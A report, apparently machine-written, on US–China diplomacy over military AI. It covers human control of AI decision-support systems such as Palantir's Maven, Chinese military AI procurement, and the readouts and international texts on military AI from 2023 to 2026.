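# US–China talks on military AI and minimum standards for decision-support systems

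## AI decision support in military command, and why the United States and China discuss it

A decision-support system is software that gives a commander assessments, predictions, target nominations or proposed plans, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The US and Chinese armed forces both build AI into these systems, which have become part of command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders receive information and give orders. Since 2023 the two governments have discussed rules for military AI in official (Track I) talks. Experts and former officials also hold unofficial (Track II) talks.

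On 20 November 2026, a day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which has been the Trump administration's official name for all AI since September 2026.) China's readout, its published summary of the meeting, is vaguer. In the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*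 (2026), Xi asks only that AI remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how much human participation is enough.

Human control is the principle that people, not machines, make certain military decisions. Governments disagree about exactly what it requires, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where in a command system the software is used.

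### One target, from sensor to strike

The US military divides targeting into six steps: find, fix (locate and identify), track, choose a weapon and a time, engage, and assess the result. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these steps. Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck, parked at the edge of a wood. A platform like the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, would process the target roughly as follows.

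1. *Sensor data.* Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals pick up traces of the truck. Maven takes in more than 150 sources, according to the Palantir demonstrations that Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes.
2. *Detection.* Computer-vision software finds the truck in an image and classifies it. On Maven's screen a yellow outline marks a possible target, and a blue one marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone.
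3. *Fusion.* Software links the image to a radio signal from the same spot and to last week's intelligence report, and treats all of it as one object. A wrong link gives the truck a history that belongs to another vehicle.
4. *Ranking.* The launcher joins a list of candidates, which software can order by threat, by confidence or by how soon each is likely to move.
5. *Proposed course of action.* A component that Palantir calls the AI Asset Tasking Recommender matches the target with an aircraft and a munition. A language model may draft the written plan.
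6. *Approval.* An officer examines the recommendation and accepts, changes or rejects it. This concrete act is human review.
7. *Strike and assessment.* A crew or a weapon carries out the order, and analysts, again with software, estimate the damage.

AI can be used in steps 2 through 5, and again at the end. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026) reports Palantir's position that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This is accurate for step 6, but the officer at that step works with what the earlier steps put on the screen, so nobody reviews a launcher that the detector missed.

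An autonomous weapon works without step 6. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets with no further human action. It may use the same detection software as a decision-support system. The difference is the procedure, which is only as good as the time and attention that go into it. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 17 people working without a break. Hurried reviewers are also at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

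Bessent's three phrasings cover very different parts of this chain. Taken literally, "any military decisions that SI makes" covers nothing in the launcher's case, because a person already makes the formal decision. A looser reading includes every outline, link and ranking in steps 2 to 5, far more than any staff could check one by one. The sentence about launching a "major military operation" might require very little, because a president's order to begin a war would satisfy it and the thousands of strikes that followed would need no further human act.

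### Classifiers and language models

Two kinds of software do most of this work, and they fail in different ways. A classifier is a model that engineers train for one task, such as labelling an image "launcher" or "lorry" and giving the label a score. Engineers know the right answer for each test image, so they can count how many launchers the classifier misses and how many lorries it flags as launchers. The results hold for conditions like those in the test, but snow, camouflage or an unfamiliar vehicle can make the classifier less accurate.

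A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, is a more general tool. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tune it to follow instructions. It can summarize forty intelligence reports in a page or draft options for an attack. Its mistakes are harder to count because a summary can omit the one report that contradicts the others and still read well, and competent officers may disagree about which of two plans was right.

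From 2022, the Pentagon's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced Maven's computer-vision models while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran its text-based functions, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A March 2026 memo put the whole system under the Chief Digital and AI Office.

### What the United States fields

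Maven began in April 2017 as an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built a full command platform. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September. That status brings stable long-term funding. Feinberg wrote that the change would also bring rigorous testing and evaluation standards and clear lines of accountability, according to Bloomberg (2026). US forces were already using the system widely against Iran.

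That war roughly doubled Maven's use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), reporting from a conference of defence officials, says that about 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley offered the figure as proof of scale, but it does not show how many of the target nominations were wrong or how often officers rejected them. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), which leaves fewer independent systems to check it against.

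Language models arrived later and have changed faster. Maven had integrated Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on allowing every lawful use. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is contesting in court. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on classified networks. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists the stated purposes as streamlining data synthesis, improving situational understanding and augmenting decision-making, all of which are decision support. One of these contracts requires human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a person familiar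 with it cited in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). If so, that contract is more specific about human involvement than anything the two presidents have published.

In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier. He added that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Neither preference nor speed is a measure of accuracy. The swap shows a practical difficulty in writing standards, because the model inside a command system can change within months, even during a war, and test results for the old model are of little use in judging its replacement.

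A separate platform, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff chatbots for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to Pentagon figures in OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI*. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers the addition of ChatGPT and Grok to the platform. The number of users is a poor guide to the use of AI in command. One official complained to Vincent that staff could not build agents on the platform or connect it to their inboxes, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home.

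On the weapons side, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have powers similar to those of an armed service to spread drones and robotic systems across the military. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The new command does not exist yet and needs legislation from Congress. Its target date is 1 October 2027, and an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth said that realistic exercises and, when possible, combat would be used to test the systems and choose which to expand, as Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for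 autonomous warfare* (2026) reports. A rule that requires a certain test result before first use in combat would conflict with that plan.

### What outsiders know about the Chinese side

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernization as three stages: mechanization, then "informatization" (networks and data), then "intelligentization" (AI and similar technologies). In July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to state media quoted in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026).

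The best evidence of what this means in practice comes from more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco and colleagues collected them, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset by hand, checking the Chinese originals. They found requests for decision-support systems at every level. Some would gather news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad. One would correlate intelligence from several sources by target location, which is step 3 of the launcher's path. Another would control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, and a few dealt with damage assessment. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a related analysis, includes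 a request for a command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. The system would run on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

These documents show what the PLA wanted but, as Probasco and colleagues say, not whether it got working software or whether any unit uses it. Most of the requests had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The collection excludes classified programmes, so it could overstate or understate Chinese capability. The documents have also gone offline, and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to them, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation.

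Evidence for claims about finished systems is weaker. Ean Libya's *«الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتقدم الصفوف.. تحول جذري بالجيش الصيني*, an Arabic-language news item, describes a "digital chief of staff" for battalion headquarters from China's National University of Defense Technology. The system combines language models with live tactical maps. In a simulated amphibious landing, it reportedly reached decisions 43 percent faster than experienced officers, with accuracy above 90 percent. The comparison involved five officers, and the news item is a second-hand account of the developers' claims, so the result is worth investigating but is weak evidence.

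The PLA wants such tools partly because its leaders doubt the judgement of their own officers, who have little combat experience, and hope that software will compensate. Probasco and colleagues make this point, as does The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) links this doubt to Xi's purges, which have removed five of the six members he named in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces.

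Lim also counted articles in the commission's newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. Those affirming that a human commander has the final say over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a steeper rise than in its AI coverage overall. Because the count is based on keywords and the paper publishes nothing without official authorisation, Lim reads it as the institution's public commitment and makes no claim about what officers believe. By contrast, the general who heads the army's engineering university argued in the journal *China Military Science* in 2026 for algorithms that produce optimal plans and AI that automates decisions in real time, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026).

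More is publicly known about American systems than Chinese ones. American officials disclose user numbers and strike totals, often to promote the system. The public evidence on the PLA consists of procurement notices, doctrine and a university's self-promotional claim, none of which includes user numbers or a record in war. This difference probably affects the bargaining too, since a rule requiring both governments to list their systems would make Beijing give up more secrecy than Washington.

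### Shared fears and possible kinds of agreement

Both governments expect AI to give them advantages and worry about where it could lead. In a 2021 position paper, China listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Probasco and colleagues warn of the same two dangers if the PLA relies too heavily on decision support. They add that the United States may have to rethink how it sends signals to a rival that uses AI to interpret them.

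Error, speed and misreading can reinforce one another. In a hypothetical case, the US Navy begins an exercise in the western Pacific, and a Chinese forecasting system using news reports and ship movements rates an attack as likely. Officers with no experience of war hesitate to overrule it, so they disperse their missile launchers. An American system detects the launchers moving and moves them up its target list. A person has approved every step, yet each side now has more evidence that the other is preparing to strike. Whether human involvement breaks this loop depends on how good the assessments are and whether the people have the time and grounds to doubt them. The stakes are highest if such assessments reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems for warning of attack, deciding on nuclear use and transmitting orders.

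There is little support for limits. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, President Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic and "I want to leave it exactly where it is". At the same time, Bessent was proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents. But some kinds of agreement require far less of a government than others.

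A norm is a shared expectation of how states behave, whether or not it is written into law. For example, states might expect an officer to review every target. A minimum standard is a stated level of testing, performance or procedure below which a system should not be used. It might require a detector to find a given share of launchers in winter imagery, or require the reviewer to see the original picture as well as the software's label. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a rival's actions easier to interpret without limiting its forces, such as a warning before a large exercise with autonomous systems. A treaty is the usual kind of binding agreement, meaning one that creates obligations under international law. Verification is the set of methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement, and not every treaty includes it.

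A minimum standard specifies what a government must do. Whether it is set out in a treaty or a voluntary pledge determines how firmly the government is committed to it. The same test for the launcher detector could appear in a treaty, a joint statement or each side's own regulations. Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments between Washington and Beijing are unlikely, but consider technical minimum standards and norms for decision support achievable. Lonergan treats the dialogue and the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, without enforcement or verification. The Shenzhen understanding is at most a norm, and so far only the American side has described it in terms of military decisions.

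## What the two governments have agreed since 2023

Since November 2023, the presidents of the United States and China have discussed AI in at least five meetings, and officials have held two rounds of talks on it, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. The record consists mainly of readouts. Each government writes its own, decides what to leave out, and sometimes reports what the other side's leader said, so a commitment is well established only when both governments have published it.

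The table compares the occasions on four questions. The first is whether there was a written text, which officials can quote back to a government that departs from it; this is hard to do with a remark. The second is whether both sides stated the commitment, because if only one did, the other can deny having made it. The third is whether the wording refers to military software, which a general phrase about AI may not cover. The fourth is whether leaders ordered follow-up work, because otherwise nobody has the job of settling what their words mean.

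| Occasion | In writing? | Do both sides state it? | Military use? | Follow-up work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Yes | Yes, that talks would take place; only the US text says they are about risk | No | Yes: the Geneva talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Two separate summaries | Only that they had exchanged views on AI's risks | No | No date, no task |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Yes: nuclear use, plus a general call for prudence | None announced |
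| Beijing, May 2026 | Chinese ministry briefing; US interviews | Yes, but the US only informally | No | Yes: a government dialogue |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, in almost the same words | No | Yes: a November session and an incident channel |
| Bessent's speech, 10 November 2026 | Yes, as prepared remarks | US only | No | A plan to exchange testing practices |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: AI under human control | Yes, in China's readout | China only | No | An "action plan" for the whole relationship, with no timetable |
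| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in military decisions | No | US only, on television | Yes | None announced |

### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year* listed agreements to restrict AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads among the anticipated outcomes, but neither government's readout contains such an agreement.

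The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirm the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) confirms the talks, listing them with a counternarcotics working group among several areas for dialogue and cooperation, but does not describe AI as a risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result modest and the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

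That difference caused trouble later, because an official preparing from the American sentence would expect to discuss dangers, while one preparing from the Chinese text would expect to discuss cooperation. China saw American restrictions as a large obstacle to cooperation in technology. In the same readout, Xi complains that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". In the American version, Biden maintained that the United States would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used against its own security.

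The two leaders also restored contacts between their armed forces, including defence policy talks and telephone calls between theatre commanders. Both readouts list these contacts separately from the AI talks, and the two tracks have remained separate.

The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, four agencies for technology, industry and economic planning, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry or an armed service so, going by those lists, nobody who buys or uses military decision-support systems took part.

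The American summary describes an exchange on "AI safety and risk management" and adds that the United States "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). China published its own summary on the WeChat blog of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. In the translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), the Chinese side "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" over AI and wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance. Each summary omits the other government's complaint. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* presents both.

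Apart from the complaints, both governments called the discussion constructive. The Americans wrote about keeping "open lines of communication", and the Chinese wrote about carrying out what the presidents had agreed near San Francisco. Neither gave a date for a second meeting.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Trump returned to office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, a Reuters report in Asia Financial, reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. This is the firmest commitment on military decisions in the record because both governments put it in writing.

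*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, recounts that a State Department official publicly urged China in May 2024 to match a promise the United States had made in 2022. The two governments apparently did not work out their one-sentence agreement on the decision to use nuclear weapons at the Geneva talks, since Reuters reported a belief that nuclear decisions had not come up there. China's agreement to even one sentence is notable because it had long resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind. The sentence covers the decision itself but leaves open how much software may shape the warning that reaches the person deciding.

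A second sentence in the American readout is more relevant to ordinary decision support. The leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Any government would describe its own programmes this way, so the sentence rules out no specific practice. It is still more direct about military use than anything in the written AI passages of September and November 2026.

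Neither government announced talks to develop either sentence. Reuters noted at the time that it was unclear whether any would follow.

### Why Geneva had no second round

Twenty-eight months passed between Geneva and the next official talks on AI. Beijing's own statements suggest that export controls were the reason. Xi had complained about them at Woodside, the Chinese delegation complained again in Geneva, and RSIS predicted that they would remain an issue in any later round. The American position could look contradictory to Beijing, because Washington wanted help making AI safe while trying to slow China's progress in building it. Refusing to schedule more talks also let China protest without giving up much.

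Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives more weight to how the two governments set up the meeting. China put diplomats who handle US relations in charge instead of the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance. It seemed to see the talks as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks. The United States sent national security and technology officials to discuss specific risks. The two sides also disagreed about what the talks could lead to. China wanted rules based on broad consensus at the UN, while the Americans avoided words like "rules" and "standards". The meeting produced no joint statement or project, so there was no unfinished work that required another meeting.

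Trump's return to office explains only the later part of the gap in the talks, because Biden remained president for eight months after Geneva without a second round. RSIS had warned in May 2024 that Trump might suspend the talks. Once he was in office, his administration was lukewarm about them, according to Geopolitechs, and its negotiations with China on AI centred on chips and computing power.

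The export-control explanation has a similar weakness, because talks resumed in September 2026 with controls still in force. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them, and three days later Xi was still calling for closer coordination on AI safety. Washington had eased some chip restrictions before the talks resumed, so China's grievance may have weakened somewhat. But the clear change by 2026 was that China had a specific AI danger of its own to worry about.

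### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic released a model called Mythos only to a limited group because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for denying China access. Later they began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. Lee argues that this gave Beijing a real reason to want a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. These concerns have little to do with how commanders choose targets.

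Trump visited Beijing that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, opens with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue.

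American officials confirmed it informally, with different emphases. Asked about guardrails on Fox News, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed them, that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", and that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Rivals can discuss terrorists and criminals more easily than their own armed forces, since neither government has to give anything up. This agenda carried over into the autumn.

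### New York and Washington, September 2026

In July Reuters reported plans for the Trump administration's first AI talks with China, to be held before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place within a trade negotiation on 20 September, when Bessent, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met in New York to discuss the economy. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covers AI in one sentence at the end. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

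Trump and Xi then met for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. China published a readout first, and *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes it at length. In the readout, Xi proposes that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and adds that AI "must be kept under human control". It also says Trump called for dialogue and stronger cooperation because AI "concerns the future of humanity". In his post earlier that day about leaving AI exactly where it is, Trump had added that China agreed and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). He may have spoken differently in private, but a Chinese paraphrase of an American president is poor evidence of American policy. The same caution applies to an American official's description of what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen.

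The written outcome followed late on 25 September, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its AI passage alongside the text that China's State Council published the next day. In both, the countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans promise the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The two texts are almost identical, and no other AI texts in the record match so closely. Such a match is rarely accidental, so officials very probably negotiated the passage word for word.

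The text is also narrow. It omits Xi's phrase about human control, which China had published a day earlier, and does not mention armed forces. It also does not define "incident", so the term might cover both a hacking tool that escapes from a company and a targeting system that misidentifies a ship, or only the first. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent's examples of possible topics were AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

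On 28 September the commerce ministry confirmed that He and Bessent would lead the dialogue, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue now has senior leaders who already meet often, which the Geneva talks lacked. But it is also exposed to the trade relationship, and would lose its host if the trade talks collapsed. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China listed the dialogue as one of eight outcomes, along with a tariff reduction on $30 billion of goods and a trade council. Trade officials also have no authority over how either army tests its software.

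### "SI" and "AI"

The two texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The American text creates a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The two governments' accounts differ on a small point, whether China accepted the American term. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. In a statement carried by Global Times, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", but kept writing "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the bulletin that announced the dialogue, does not use the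 American term. Beijing's wording is polite but does not confirm the agreement that the White House reported.

The new name could also cause confusion in a written standard. Outside the administration, "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used it that way in a November essay about systems a thousand times smarter than people. Someone with that meaning in mind would read Bessent's words about "military decisions that SI makes" as a rule for a future machine and conclude that the rule doesn't cover Maven, which produces outlines and ranked lists, although Maven fits the administration's definition. Listing the functions the standard covers, such as nominating targets or proposing plans, would avoid this confusion in both languages.

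### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Another purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". As prepared remarks by the lead American negotiator, these are good evidence of what Washington wanted, but not of what Beijing had accepted. He linked human judgement with testing, as a minimum standard for decision support would have to do. But he described testing models before their release, and he spoke of command over "this technology" without referring to military decisions.

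Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". China had already published the same phrase about control in September, without the word "always". The presidents also agreed to "map out an action plan" for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

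The American account comes from spoken remarks that Bessent and Trump made on 20 November. In a CNBC interview, Bessent presented the agreement on military decisions as settled and as one of the main achievements of the trip. Trump told reporters at the White House that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His wording describes future work, and no details followed about the content of the guardrails or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the same week, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports.

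The United States had not published a readout by the day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The following week VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military commitment. Trump and Xi did issue a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, which repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

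The gap between Bessent's account and China's has two plausible explanations. One is that Xi agreed to the military point in conversation and Beijing chose not to publish it. China's readout also left out the trade truce, farm purchases, rare earths and chip controls, so the omission of military AI is only weak evidence that the subject did not come up. The other is that Xi repeated his general phrase about human control and Bessent gave it a military meaning. The Chinese wording in September supports this explanation, because it was nearly identical and nobody claimed a military agreement then. The disagreement over the term "SI" also supports it, because Washington again announced more agreement than Beijing would confirm.

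The public record does not settle the matter, though a one-sentence statement from China's foreign or defence ministry could. Until then, Bessent's version is only an American account of a conversation. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is narrower but much better supported. Anyone drafting a standard for decision support can cite Lima as common ground, but Shenzhen only as a starting point for further talks.

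Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the Shenzhen understanding. Liao told VOA that officers under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. Liao also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war, escalate a conflict or prolong one. The two governments could use the follow-up talks to develop them.

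It is unclear whether those talks are on schedule. In the September texts, the two governments promised another exchange in November, which The Korea Times took to mean the Shenzhen summit. Neither VOA nor KJZZ mentions a separate session of the dialogue in its account of the trip. If the November exchange was the presidents' one-hour meeting, with trade, Taiwan and Iran also on the agenda, then experts from the two sides have met on AI only once since Geneva.

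The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chips may crowd AI safety off the agenda, because China has threatened countermeasures against the November export rules and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

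## What existing international texts say

The Shenzhen understanding exists only in spoken remarks, but governments have been writing principles for military AI for several years. Drafters of a US–China standard could borrow from a declaration the United States launched in 2023, the outcome documents of three international summits, two UN General Assembly resolutions and the talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The text that covers decision-support systems in the most detail dates from February 2026, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

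| Text | Date | Support | United States | China | Wording on decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | February 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Launched it | Did not join | Not named, but the definition of AI includes "generating recommendations" |
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states | Signed | Signed | Humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" |
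| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 states | Signed | Did not sign | Names "decision-support systems for combat operations" as a priority |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 states | Did not sign | Did not sign | Systems "should support, not replace" human judgement |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Late 2024 | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining (in committee) | For | Neither opposed nor abstained | Military AI in general |
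| General Assembly resolution 80/58 | December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Military AI in general |
| Elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons | September 2026 | Consensus of the expert group | Did not block | Did not block | Outside the subject of the talks |

The declaration and the summit documents are political commitments, and the General Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. Governments have not yet decided whether an instrument on autonomous weapons would be binding.

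### The American declaration

The Biden administration released the Political Declaration on the last day of a summit in The Hague, according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026). States join by endorsing it. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting in March 2024, where the endorsing states planned three working groups. That work stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. Negotiators can still borrow from the text, but states no longer meet to work out how to apply it.

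Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration lists ten measures, lettered A to J, each beginning "States should". It doesn't use the phrase "decision support", but its definition of AI covers software that makes predictions or recommendations and performs tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm". Maven's ranked list of targets falls within that definition. Measure G, on training, also names automation bias as a risk that users should learn to mitigate.

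China probably objected more to the declaration's US-led process than to its content. At the Hague summit, China recommended working through the UN while the United States offered its own framework, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Little in the ten measures conflicts with what Chinese diplomats say about prudence and human control, and China signed the summit's own document that same week. But the declaration leaves further refinement to "the endorsing States", so by joining, Beijing would have accepted a text launched in Washington and discussed its future at meetings Washington hosted.

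### Three summits on responsible military AI

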